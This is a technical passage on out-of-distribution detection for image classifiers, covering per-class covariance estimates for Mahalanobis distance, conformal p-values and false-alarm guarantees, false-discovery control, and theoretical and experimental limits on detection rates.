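The disadvantage is that the classes may have different covariances. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, compared the estimated matrices for every pair of ImageNet classes, using 128 principal components of ViT-B features. The matrices differed more than sampling error would explain if all classes were Gaussian with the same covariance. Heavy tails could produce some of this difference, but individual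 classes also tended to have larger or smaller variances than average in nearly all directions at once, which suggests real differences in spread.

Their hierarchical model is a compromise between shared and separate matrices. It treats the covariance of each class as a random draw from a distribution centred on the shared matrix Σ₀. For a class with N images and sample covariance S_c, the estimate is approximately

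(kΣ₀ + NS_c)/(k + N).

The number k acts like a count of extra images whose covariance is Σ₀. If k is very large, every class uses the shared matrix, and if k is zero, each class uses its own. With N = 1,200 and k = 1,200, the estimate is halfway between the two matrices. The method chooses k to fit the training data, so it needs no OOD examples.

The novelty score compares the probability that an input belongs to a known class with the probability that it comes from a new one. With a shared covariance, this score is close to the relative Mahalanobis distance of Ren and colleagues when each class has many samples and the class means are far apart relative to the variation within classes. This gives a second justification for the relative distance, but only when OOD inputs form new classes whose means and covariance are generated in the same way as those of the known classes.

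Linderman and colleagues tested four versions. Two of them rotate the features so that the shared covariance is diagonal, then use diagonal matrices. They therefore ignore only correlations that differ between classes, unlike the diagonal estimator in the few-shot experiment. The "scaled diagonal" version adds one factor per class that scales all of that class's variances. The table gives AUROC on the OpenOOD benchmarks.

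| Covariance | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 89.8% | 92.4% | 80.2% | 83.0% | 79.3% | 92.7% |
| Full, per class | 90.6% | 93.5% | 79.2% | 81.2% | 70.7% | 86.3% |
| Diagonal, per class | 89.1% | 90.9% | 79.2% | 82.9% | 80.6% | 90.9% |
| Scaled diagonal, per class | 88.3% | 90.7% | 78.1% | 79.3% | 81.0% | 90.7% |

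Using a separate full covariance matrix for each class helped only on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images per class for 512 features. On CIFAR-100, which has 500 images per class for the same number of features, the full matrices did worse than the shared matrix. They did much worse on ImageNet, which has about 1,200 images per class for 768 features, even though the model could use information from other classes. Linderman and colleagues suspect that a single k for all directions is too crude for large matrices.

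The diagonal versions improved near-OOD detection on ImageNet but worsened far-OOD detection. On the near sets, they beat the ordinary relative distance, which reached 80.0%, by at most one point, and the near average includes the contaminated SSB-hard set. For features like these, a shared covariance is a sensible starting point unless each class has many times more images than there are features.

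## Setting the threshold and guaranteeing the false-alarm rate

Setting the threshold on a calibration set of m held-out normal inputs avoids both the Gaussian assumption and the bias of training distances. It limits the false-alarm rate for any novelty score, any number of dimensions and any nominal distribution P.

### The conformal p-value

The conformal p-value of a new input x is its rank among the calibration scores, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

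p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score at least s(x)) / (m+1).

The detector flags x if p(x) ≤ α. For example, if the calibration set is the 20 normal scores in the table at the start of this report, an input that scores 4.1 has a p-value of 3/21, or 14%, because two of the 20 scores are at least 4.1. A score of 6.5 is higher than all 20, so its p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%, and the detector flags that input at α = 5%.

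The guarantee follows from a short argument about ranks. Suppose the new input is normal and no two scores are equal.

1. Put the new input together with the m calibration inputs. All m+1 come from P, and the score was fixed before we saw any of them, so each is equally likely to have the highest score, the second highest, and so on.
2. If the new input has the j-th highest score, its p-value is j/(m+1).
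3. The detector therefore flags it if j is at most ℓ = ⌊α(m+1)⌋, the whole-number part of α(m+1).
4. This happens with probability ℓ/(m+1), which is at most α and more than α − 1/(m+1).

Ties can only raise the p-value, so the upper limit still holds when they occur. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, credit the result to Vovk and colleagues.

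The argument does not require a good score. Assigning random numbers to inputs also keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α, although it is useless for detection. At α = 5%, the calibration set needs at least 19 inputs. With fewer, the smallest possible p-value is above 5%, so the detector can never flag anything.

### What the proof assumes

Step 1 assumes that the calibration inputs and the new normal input are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. In deployment this can fail in several ways:

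- The normal data change. A factory calibrates its detector in summer, and by winter the light in the hall is different.
- The calibration inputs are related to each other. A thousand frames from one video resemble each other more than they resemble a frame from the next video.
- Someone selects the calibration inputs. If staff discard blurred photographs before calibration but the camera still takes them afterwards, the detector will flag too many.

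If the scores of normal data are Gaussian and their mean rises by only half a standard deviation, a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate will give a rate of 12.6%.

Step 1 also assumes that the calibration inputs were not used to fit any part of the score, including the network. Training a classifier moves the features of its training images towards their class means, so those images usually score lower than new ones, and a threshold set on them is too low. Keeping some images out of the covariance estimate doesn't help if the network was trained on them.

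Choosing a detector also counts as fitting. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) includes an exercise in which calibrating two models and keeping the one with the lower error on the calibration data breaks the guarantee. Suppose a user calibrates 20 detectors on the same 99 inputs and keeps the one with the lowest threshold, hoping it accepts the smallest region. If the 20 detectors' scores are independent and have the same distribution, the chosen detector's false-alarm rate averages more than 9% instead of 5%. The user should compare detectors on one set of inputs and calibrate the chosen one on another.

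The rule against reusing calibration data has one exception. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) explains that the score may depend on the calibration and test inputs if shuffling them all together leaves the score function unchanged. For example, we can rescale the features using the pooled calibration and test inputs, but not using the calibration inputs alone.

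### The rate for one calibration set

The false-alarm rate of α is guaranteed on average over both calibration sets and new inputs. A user has only one calibration set, and if its highest scores happen to be low, the threshold will be too low for every later input.

If the inputs are independent draws from P and there are no ties, we know exactly how much the rate varies. The detector flags inputs that score above the ℓ-th highest calibration score. Replace each score by the probability that a normal input scores higher. These probabilities are uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the score, and the realised false-alarm rate is the ℓ-th smallest of m of them. It therefore follows a Beta(ℓ, m+1−ℓ) distribution. When α(m+1) is a whole number, the mean is α and the standard deviation is

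√(α(1−α)/(m+2)).

The table shows the effect at α = 5%. The third column gives the false-alarm rate that one calibration set in 20 will exceed. The last column gives the stricter p-value limit needed for 95% confidence that the realised rate is at most 5%.

| Calibration inputs m | Standard deviation of the rate | Rate exceeded by 1 set in 20 | p-value limit for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
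| 19 | 4.8 points | 14.6% | none |
| 99 | 2.2 points | 9.0% | 2.0% |
| 999 | 0.7 points | 6.2% | 3.9% |
| 1,999 | 0.5 points | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| 9,999 | 0.2 points | 5.4% | 4.6% |

With fewer than 59 calibration inputs, no threshold chosen from their scores gives 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. With 58 inputs, even a threshold at the highest score has a 0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 5.1% chance of a false-alarm rate above 5%.

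The relative error is larger at small α, because fewer calibration inputs determine the threshold. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that a detector calibrated on 1,600 inputs with a target of 1% could easily have a false-alarm rate above 1.5%.

The Beta result requires more than exchangeability. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the empirical distribution of the calibration scores must also converge to the true score distribution as m grows, which is not guaranteed when the inputs are exchangeable but not independent.

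### Why the number of dimensions drops out

The bound on the smallest ball in 768 dimensions was useless even with 50,000 inputs, because it had to hold for every ball at once. Calibration needs much less data, since once the score is fixed, the only choice left is the threshold, a single number.

The regions that different thresholds accept lie inside one another. Given two inputs with different scores, no threshold can accept the higher-scoring one and flag the other, so this family of regions has a VC dimension of 1, whatever d is. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality gives a sharp bound for it. With probability at least 1−δ, the share of calibration inputs above a threshold differs from the true false-alarm rate by at most

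√(ln(2/δ)/(2m))

for every threshold at once. With m = 1,000 and 95% confidence, this is 0.043. With 50,000 inputs it is 0.006, compared with a tolerance of 2.3 for balls.

A bound that holds for all thresholds at once lets the user look at the scores before choosing one. But if 5% of 1,000 calibration inputs score above the threshold, an error of up to 0.043 is large by comparison, and the true false-alarm rate could be from 0.7% to 9.3%. If the target rate is fixed in advance, the Beta distribution narrows this range to about 3.7% to 6.4%.

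Bates and colleagues develop bounds that also hold for every threshold but are tighter where the false-alarm rate is small. These turn an ordinary conformal p-value into a slightly larger one that is valid for the calibration set in hand, with a chosen confidence. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence, one version turns a p-value of 0.025 into 0.038, whereas the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz bound gives 0.064. The smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046, instead of about 0.040. (Bates and colleagues print "> 0.1" for the last figure, but their formula gives 0.040.)

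### Many tests and few real alarms

The false-discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are false. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test inputs are OOD, and 80 of those 100 have a p-value of at most 5%. Flagging at 5% raises 80 correct alarms and about 45 false ones (5% of the other 900 inputs), so about 36% of the alarms are false.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false-discovery rate by adapting the p-value limit to the number of small p-values:

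1. Choose a target, such as 10%, and sort the p-values of the N test inputs from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 10% × k/N.
3. Flag the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

If 70 of the OOD inputs have p-values below 0.0077, about 7 of the 900 normal inputs do too, so the procedure flags about 77 inputs. The limit for 77 flagged inputs is 0.1 × 77/1,000, or 0.0077. About 9% of the alarms are false, and the procedure detects ten fewer OOD inputs.

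Rarer anomalies need a much larger calibration set. If 10 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, catching them all with one false alarm means k = 11 and a p-value limit of 0.00011. No p-value can be that small with fewer than 9,090 calibration inputs. With 1,999, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0005, and the procedure flags nothing unless at least 50 inputs reach it. Only about 15 would, the 10 OOD inputs and about five normal ones, so the procedure would usually flag nothing even with a perfect score.

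The standard proof for this procedure assumes independent p-values, but conformal p-values share one calibration set. If the calibration scores are unusually low, every test input gets a smaller p-value. Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between the p-values of two normal inputs is 1/(m+2), and that applying the same transformation to both p-values, such as taking logarithms, doesn't change it.

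This tiny correlation can invalidate a test that combines evidence from many inputs. Fisher's method sums the logarithms of the p-values to decide whether a batch contains any OOD inputs. If the batch is three times as large as the calibration set and both are large, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% raises a false alarm for 20.5% of batches with no OOD inputs. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is at least 71.7%. Bates and colleagues give a corrected version of the test.

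The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still works because the dependence is positive. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this by adding one normal test input A to the calibration set:

1. For every other test input, count how many of these m+1 scores are at least as high as its own.
2. These counts treat the m+1 inputs alike, so they contain no information about A's rank among them. A's p-value is therefore independent of the counts.
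3. The p-value of another test input is (1 + its count)/(m+1), less 1/(m+1) if A scores at least as high as that input.
4. With the counts fixed, a larger p-value for A means that A outscores fewer of the other inputs. Their p-values can then only rise or stay the same.

Earlier work showed that the procedure controls the false-discovery rate under this kind of dependence. Bates and colleagues prove the same for a more powerful version that uses Storey's correction, which estimates the share of normal inputs.

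Again, the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. Bates and colleagues tested it with isolation forest, a detector based on random decision trees, and a target false-discovery rate of 20%. For one tenth of the training and calibration sets, the false-discovery rate was above the figures in the table. "Adjusted" p-values are valid for the particular calibration set being used, with 90% confidence.

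| Dataset | False-discovery rate exceeded by 1 set in 10, ordinary | Same, adjusted | Average detection rate, ordinary | Same, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card fraud | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Network intrusions (KDDCup99) | 23.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 68.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |

The adjustment removes almost no detections when anomalies stand out clearly, as in the shuttle data, but it removed most of the detections on the digits. The ordinary p-values are the better choice on the digits for a user who can tolerate a false-discovery rate of 27% in an unlucky case.

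### Samples too small to split

A factory with only 40 photographs of good parts can hardly set aside half of them for calibration. The remaining 20 may be too few to fit a good score, and at α = 5% the detector can flag a new part only if that part's score is higher than all 20 calibration scores.

Leave-one-out conformal detection uses every photograph for both purposes:

1. For each of the n normal inputs xᵢ, fit the detector to the other n−1.
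2. Use this detector to score both xᵢ and the new input x.
3. Count the fits in which xᵢ scores at least as high as x.
4. Add one to the count and divide by n+1. The result takes the place of the p-value.

The proven limit on the average false-alarm rate is 2α instead of α. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove it for prediction intervals by treating the comparisons as a tournament. Each pair among the n+1 normal inputs plays one game, in which we fit the detector to the other n−1 inputs and the higher score wins. The detector flags an input that loses or ties at most α(n+1)−1 of its games. Suppose k inputs meet this condition. Each game between two of them has at most one winner, so at least one of them loses or ties at least (k−1)/2 of these games. Therefore (k−1)/2 is at most α(n+1)−1, which means k is less than 2α(n+1). The new input is equally likely to be any of the n+1, so the detector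 flags it with probability below 2α.

Cross-conformal detection saves time by leaving out groups of inputs. With ten groups it needs only ten fits, but its proven limit on the false-alarm rate is weaker. For n = 100 and α = 5%, the limit is 25.5%, compared with 10% for leaving out one input at a time. Angelopoulos and colleagues say the rate is generally about α in practice. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, tested such methods with a range of detectors and datasets, and recommend them as a practical compromise between a single split and full conformal detection, which refits the detector with each new input included.

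Full conformal detection keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α on average over training samples, but the rate for a particular sample can be much higher. For continuous data, Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which roughly a fraction α of training samples produce a detector that flags every new normal input. The average stays at or below α because the other samples produce few or no false alarms. This score is artificial, and ordinary scores may behave well, but the example shows that no theorem covering all scores can rule out such failures.

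These methods must also refit everything that was trained on the inputs they leave out. A factory that uses a frozen network trained on ImageNet needs to refit only the detector. If the network was trained on the 40 photographs, leave-one-out detection requires training it 40 times.

### OOD inputs in the calibration set

Calibration data often contain a few stray OOD inputs. Their high scores usually push the threshold up, so the detector flags too few inputs.

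Bashari and colleagues give a bound for m₀ normal and m₁ OOD calibration inputs. If A is the average share of these OOD inputs that score no higher than the threshold, the false-alarm rate is at most

α − (m₁/(m₀+1)) × (1−α−A).

Suppose 30 of 1,000 calibration inputs are OOD and α = 5%. If all 30 score above the threshold, A is 0 and the false-alarm rate is at most 2.1%. If all 30 score below it, A is 1 and the limit is 5.15%, just above α. A little contamination therefore can't raise the false-alarm rate much, but it can greatly reduce detection.

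The effect on ImageNet is probably small. If the calibration set includes the 655 mislabelled validation images that Rozumnyi and colleagues found, the formula gives a limit of about 4.6% for their best detector.

Removing all the highest calibration scores makes the threshold too low, because some of them belong to unusual normal inputs. Bashari and colleagues instead have a person check the inputs with the highest scores and remove only those that are OOD. They prove that this approximately preserves the guarantee if the person checks at most α(m+1) inputs.

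They tested both remedies on ResNet-18 features, with CIFAR-10 as normal data and six OOD sets. The target false-alarm rate was 1%, and the training data were contaminated to the same degree as the calibration data. The last column gives the detection rate relative to that with the untreated set, so a value of 2 would mean twice as many detections.

| Calibration set | False-alarm rate, 1% contamination | False-alarm rate, 5% contamination | Relative detection rate, 5% contamination |
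|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| Highest scores removed | 1.7% | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| 50 highest scores checked | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| All OOD images removed | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.96 |

Removing the highest scores gave by far the most detections, but only because the false-alarm rate rose to more than three times the target. Checking 50 images gave most of the benefit of a perfectly clean set. Checking 50 random images instead, and calibrating on only the clean ones, was useless at this target because the smallest possible p-value was at least 1/51, or about 2%.

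### When the normal data change

If the normal data come from several known groups, a change in how common each group is can raise the false-alarm rate. Setting a separate threshold for each group prevents this. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that comparing each input only with calibration inputs from its own group keeps the average rate at or below α within every group, and therefore for any mixture of them. For example, a factory with two cameras could set each camera's threshold using only calibration images from that camera.

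For an image classifier, the groups can be the predicted classes, which are available for every input. This would correct detectors that flag some predicted classes far more often than others, but it splits the calibration set among the classes. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class. At α = 5%, a predicted class with 50 calibration images has an average false-alarm rate of 3.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points.

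In *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024) handle gradual changes, such as a rise in temperature, by giving more weight to calibration inputs recorded under similar conditions. They assume that the distribution of conditions may change but that the measurements under any given conditions behave as before. The false-alarm rate can then exceed α by at most an amount that depends on how much the relative frequency of conditions varies within the weighting window. If this frequency varies smoothly, the excess vanishes as the window shrinks.

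If the window is too narrow, there may be no calibration input close to the new one, and the formula that Wu and colleagues use then returns a random number between 0 and 1. The detector flags 5% of such inputs at random, so it keeps its false-alarm rate but cannot detect anything. This would happen to practically every input if the "conditions" were a 768-dimensional feature vector, because even the nearest of 50,000 Gaussian features is far away. The method is better suited to changes in a few recorded quantities, such as temperature or time of day. If the measurements themselves change, for example because the lens is scratched, the method can't correct for it and the user needs new calibration data.

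## Why a low false-alarm rate does not guarantee detection

A calibrated threshold limits the average false-alarm rate for any novelty score, but it does not guarantee a detection rate, because that depends on the unknown OOD distribution Q.

### OOD inputs can lie inside any accepted region

Suppose a detector accepts a region C that contains a share 1−α of the distribution P of normal inputs, so its false-alarm rate is α. If the distribution Q of novel inputs puts all its probability inside C, the detection rate is zero. Such a Q always exists, and it can be very similar to P. For example, Q could be the distribution of the normal inputs that this detector accepts.

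A detector that flags every input at random with probability α catches a share α of OOD inputs, whatever their distribution Q. If a detector with the same false-alarm rate flags some normal inputs with probability above α, it must flag others with probability below α to keep the average at α. When OOD inputs are concentrated among those it flags less often, it catches fewer of them than random flagging would. No detector can guarantee a detection rate above α for every Q, since Q can be arbitrarily close to the distribution P of normal inputs.

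### The ceiling for a particular Q

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same region. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If a detector flags the region A, then P(A) is at most α, and Q(A) can exceed P(A) by at most this distance. Therefore

detection rate ≤ α + total variation distance.

For example, let normal inputs follow a standard normal distribution on a line, and let OOD inputs follow the same distribution shifted by 1.645. The total variation distance is 0.59, so at α = 5% the ceiling on the detection rate is 64%. The best detector at that α flags everything above 1.645 and catches 50% of OOD inputs, so the ceiling is not always achievable.

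A large distance between P and Q does not ensure good detection either, because the region where they differ most depends on Q, and a user with only normal data does not know where that region is.

### Features can only lower the ceiling

Flagging a region of feature space means flagging every input that the feature map φ sends there. Every detector on features is therefore also a detector on inputs, but if φ maps different inputs to the same feature, some detectors on inputs have no equivalent on features. Passing P and Q through φ can therefore reduce the total variation distance between them but never increase it.

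Suppose a network φ ignores colour, and the only faulty parts are good parts in the wrong colour. The distributions of good and faulty parts do not overlap in the input space, so a detector working there could in principle catch every faulty part. The two distributions are identical in the feature space, so a detector that uses only the features and has a false-alarm rate of at most α can catch no more than a share α of the faulty parts.

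*Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) applies the same inequality to the layers of a network. The best possible rule that uses the earlier layers and the last one is at least as good as the best possible rule that uses only the last. Adding the earlier layers can still make a rule learned from limited data worse, because the rule then has more inputs.

Experiments with earlier layers support this. In *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025), replacing the last layer with a single earlier one gave small and inconsistent gains at best, but combining several layers consistently helped CLIP networks, which learn from images and their captions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that adding earlier layers substantially improved nearest-neighbour distance but not relative Mahalanobis distance. The most useful layer also varied with the OOD dataset,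 so choosing one in advance requires some knowledge of Q.

### The price of not knowing the direction

Even if the features lose no information, a detector has to check for changes in many directions at once. Suppose in-distribution features follow a standard normal distribution in 768 dimensions, with a known mean and covariance, and OOD features follow the same distribution shifted by some distance. The table gives the shift, in standard deviations, at which a detector with a false-alarm rate of α = 5% detects half of the OOD inputs.

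| What the user knows about the shift | Shift needed |
|---|---|
| Its exact direction | 1.6 |
| Its axis, but not which way along it | 2.0 |
| That it lies within 10 known dimensions | 3.0 |
| That it lies within 100 known dimensions | 5.0 |
| Nothing | 8.1 |

The last row uses the full Mahalanobis distance. A shift of length δ raises the average squared distance by δ², but the squared distances of normal inputs have a standard deviation of √(2d), or about 39. Catching half of the OOD inputs requires δ² to be about 1.645 times this standard deviation, so the required shift grows as the fourth root of d. At a shift of 1.6, where the detector with the right direction catches half of the OOD inputs, the full distance catches only 5.8%.

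If every direction from the mean is equally likely, the likelihood ratio depends only on the distance from the mean and increases with it. So by the Neyman-Pearson lemma, Mahalanobis distance has the highest average detection rate of any detector with the same false-alarm rate α.

At a shift of 8.1, P and Q hardly overlap (their total variation distance is above 0.999), but a user who doesn't know the direction of the shift still misses half of the OOD inputs. Guessing a direction is worse. A detector that watches one fixed direction catches only 5.7% of OOD inputs on average if the true direction is random.

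### Is OOD detection learnable?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, study whether any algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs from normal data alone. In the simplest case there is one normal class, and a share π of test inputs is OOD. The risk of a detector is then

(1−π) × false-alarm rate + π × miss rate.

The algorithm chooses a detector from a given family, such as all networks of a certain size. OOD detection is learnable if the algorithm's expected risk approaches the lowest risk in the family as the normal sample grows. The same rate must hold for every allowed combination of P, Q and π.

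This is impossible if P and Q overlap and the family includes one detector that accepts every input and another that flags every input. Suppose P is a standard normal distribution and Q is the same distribution shifted by 2.

1. If almost all test inputs are normal, accepting everything has almost no risk. A successful algorithm's false-alarm rate must therefore approach zero.
2. If almost all test inputs are OOD, flagging everything has almost no risk. The miss rate must therefore approach zero too.
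3. The normal sample is the same in both cases and contains no information about π, so one detector has to meet both requirements. Its risk at π = 1/2 would then also approach zero.
4. But at π = 1/2, the overlap means that no detector can have a risk below 15.9%.

This proof depends on the demanding goal of finding the best trade-off between false alarms and misses for every π. A user who fixes α has already chosen a trade-off and does not need to meet that goal.

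*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the problem remains when the goal is changed to AUROC, which does not depend on π. For example, suppose the only possible inputs are A and B, which are equally common in normal data. If all OOD inputs are A, ranking A as more novel gives an AUROC of 0.75. If they are all B, the same ranking gives 0.25. The training data is identical in both cases, and no ranking does well in both.

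The results depend on which pairs of P and Q are possible. The table gives the main results for the risk defined above, with a single normal class.

| Possible pairs of P and Q | Further conditions | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | The family offers at least two ways of dividing inputs into normal and OOD | No |
| Pairs that do not overlap | The family has a finite VC dimension, can flag any given input, and has no limit on how many inputs a detector accepts | No |
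| Pairs that do not overlap, with finitely many possible inputs | The family contains every possible detector, except perhaps the one that flags everything | Yes |
| Pairs with one of finitely many P | For each P, a single detector comes close to the fewest false alarms and the fewest misses against every allowed Q | Yes |
| Pairs whose equal mixture has a density between 1/b and b | Some detector in the family makes no errors, and the family has a finite VC dimension | Yes |

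The second row may be surprising, because a finite VC dimension is normally enough for learning. Suppose a data line has no noise, so normal readings are exactly −4 or 4 volts, and the detector must accept a single interval. If faults produce 0 volts, an interval that accepts both normal readings also accepts every fault. This is still the best choice when faults are rare, but when they are common it is better to accept only one of the normal readings. The normal data are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to determine which one applies. A richer family could handle this example, but any family with a finite VC dimension will fail on some more complicated arrangement.

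Digital images meet the finiteness condition in the third row because a grid of pixels can be filled in only finitely many ways, but this helps little in practice. A family that contains nearly every possible detector places no restriction on unseen images, so the algorithm can learn which images are normal only by seeing almost all of them.

### When the smallest region provably works

The last row of the table gives conditions under which the minimum-volume idea works. The density in that row is taken with respect to a finite reference measure μ. Let G be the true normal region and Ĝ the smallest region in the family that contains the whole normal sample.

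1. With enough data, Ĝ leaves out only a small share ε of P.
2. Q has no probability inside G, so the lower limit on the mixture's density means that P has a density of at least 2/b there. The part of G that Ĝ leaves out therefore has a volume of at most bε/2.
3. Ĝ is no larger than G, so the part of Ĝ outside G also has a volume of at most bε/2.
4. Q has a density of at most 2b, so the miss rate is at most b²ε.

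The limits on the density prevent OOD inputs from concentrating in a small region that the normal sample does not exclude. But b can be enormous in high dimensions. If normal data fill a ball in 768 dimensions and μ is uniform on the smallest cube around it, b must be at least about 10⁸⁶⁷, which makes the bound useless. A different μ could give a small b, but choosing it requires knowing roughly where the OOD inputs are.

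Fang and colleagues define far-OOD inputs as those lying more than a fixed distance τ from every possible normal input. If the feature space is closed and bounded, nearest-neighbour distance detects all of them with enough training data, because the training inputs fill the normal region more and more densely. However, this may take an unrealistic amount of data in high dimensions, where even the nearest training input is usually far away.

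*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learnability by letting the amount of data needed depend on the distributions involved. Several cases that are impossible under the stricter definition become learnable, but a user who does not know Q cannot tell in advance how much data is enough.

### The oracle experiments

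The theory leaves open how much these limits matter for real networks. Li and colleagues measured this with detectors that had access to OOD data, which they call oracles. They took two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1K, and used Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, another set of images from new classes, as OOD data. They then divided the errors of Mahalanobis distance into parts:

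- **Indistinguishable features.** They trained a linear classifier on both normal and OOD features and tested it on new ones. On the harder OOD sets, even this classifier could not clearly separate the two groups. They treat the gap between its AUROC and 1 as an error that no detector using the same features can remove.
- **Irrelevant features.** They computed the principal components of normal and OOD features together and kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the linear classifier.

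The gain from removing irrelevant directions is consistent with the Gaussian example. In that example, a shift of 8.1 gives an AUROC of about 0.87 if the distance uses all 768 dimensions, but nearly 1 if it uses only 32 dimensions that contain the whole shift.

The useful directions differed between OOD sets. On the smaller vision transformer, the 32 components chosen using ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that set but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist significantly worse. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, which are designed to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions using only normal data, did not match the oracle-chosen components on ImageNet-OOD. On the transformers, they improved detection very little or made it worse.

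The first part of the division is less certain than its name suggests, because a linear classifier can miss differences that a curved boundary would find, such as a difference in spread around the same mean. The classifier's error is therefore evidence of lost information, but it doesn't prove that every detector must fail. The size of the second part is also slightly optimistic, because the number of components was the best of four for each OOD set.

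In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish planes, cats and trucks, reaching 95% accuracy, and then used dogs as OOD inputs. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Features such as fur or legs are enough to separate cats from vehicles, so the network did not have to learn features that separate cats from dogs. A plot of the first two principal components shows the dogs' features overlapping almost entirely with the cats'. The method probably failed because the network had lost the information that distinguishes the two animals, although the other components might still separate them.

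Scores based on class probabilities cannot recover information missing from the features, because the last layer computes the probabilities from those features. These scores also rate an image as more novel when its predicted class is uncertain. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so their predicted class is uncertain even though they are normal. When the normal data consisted entirely of such photographs, these scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

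Li and colleagues conclude that using a classifier trained only on normal classes to detect OOD inputs is fundamentally flawed. Their experiments show that such detectors can fail badly and that we cannot tell when from normal data alone. Several of the detectors still catch nearly all the plants in iNaturalist, so the experiments do not show that they are useless. Each of the main replies changes one of the premises behind the failures.

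### Broader pretraining

Pretraining on more varied images changes the feature map φ. A network that has learned to recognise many kinds of animal is more likely to give cats and dogs different features, even if the detector's normal data contain only cats. This can increase the highest achievable detection rate, but the detector still has no information about which differences matter.

Li and colleagues accept that pretraining generally helps but find that it does so slowly. They tested twelve networks, the largest being ViT-G/14, a DINOv2 network pretrained on images from the internet. On ImageNet-OOD, the linear oracle's AUROC was still more than five points below 100%, and a large gap remained between the oracle and the best ordinary detector.

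Janiak and colleagues report a more encouraging result on NINCO, where relative Mahalanobis distance sometimes worked at least as well with networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K as with the same networks after fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K. Useful features therefore do not have to come from training on the normal classes. But on the mislabelled ImageNet images that Rozumnyi and colleagues collected, every combination of supervised network and detector, including those with the very large DINOv3-7B, accepted most of the OOD images when it accepted 95% of normal ones.

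### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure drops the assumption that no OOD examples are available. The network also trains on images from an auxiliary collection of outliers, and the loss penalises confident class predictions on them. These outliers stand in for Q, so the method depends on how well they represent the OOD inputs that arrive later.

Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. It improved detection on most sets of new classes but not on MNIST's handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. It also made the network less accurate on normal images. On altered images of known classes, accuracy fell by more than 10%, so the method can be harmful if the user wants the network to handle such changes.

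How well an explicit "other" class works also depends on the examples used to train it. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" class. It recognised bottles and cans as "other", but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

Suitable outliers can be hard to collect. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of detecting machine defects from sound, where a large and varied set of outliers may not exist. Its detector can work without outliers or use however many are available.

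Words can also supply information about Q. Some networks compare images with text, so a user can give them a list of things that would count as OOD. In tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, using such a list improved on the best detector based on class scores by 1.4 to 8.7 points for six of eight such networks. They suggest that the size of the list and the choice of words are crucial.

### Unlabelled data

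*Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) uses a second, unlabeled sample that contains both normal and OOD inputs. A factory, for example, could use photographs of recent output, most of which show good parts. This drops the assumption that the detector has no data from Q, but nobody has to identify the faulty parts.

Let f and q be the densities of normal and OOD inputs, and let π be the share of OOD inputs in the unlabelled sample. The density of that sample divided by f is

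(1−π) + πq/f.

This ratio increases with q/f, so both rank inputs in the same order. We can therefore train a classifier to separate the normal sample from the unlabelled one without knowing π. With enough data, its ranking will be the best one for detecting Q. In the Gaussian example, the unlabelled sample could reveal the direction of the shift, which would reduce the shift needed from 8.1 to as little as 1.6.

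The method needs much more data when OOD inputs are rare. If a detector flags a share r of the unlabelled sample, its detection rate is (r − (1−π)α)/π, so any error in r grows by a factor of 1/π. With 10,000 unlabelled inputs, an OOD share of π = 1%, a false-alarm rate of α = 5% and a true detection rate of 50%, the standard error is 0.23 percentage points for r and 23 points for the detection rate, even if we know π exactly.

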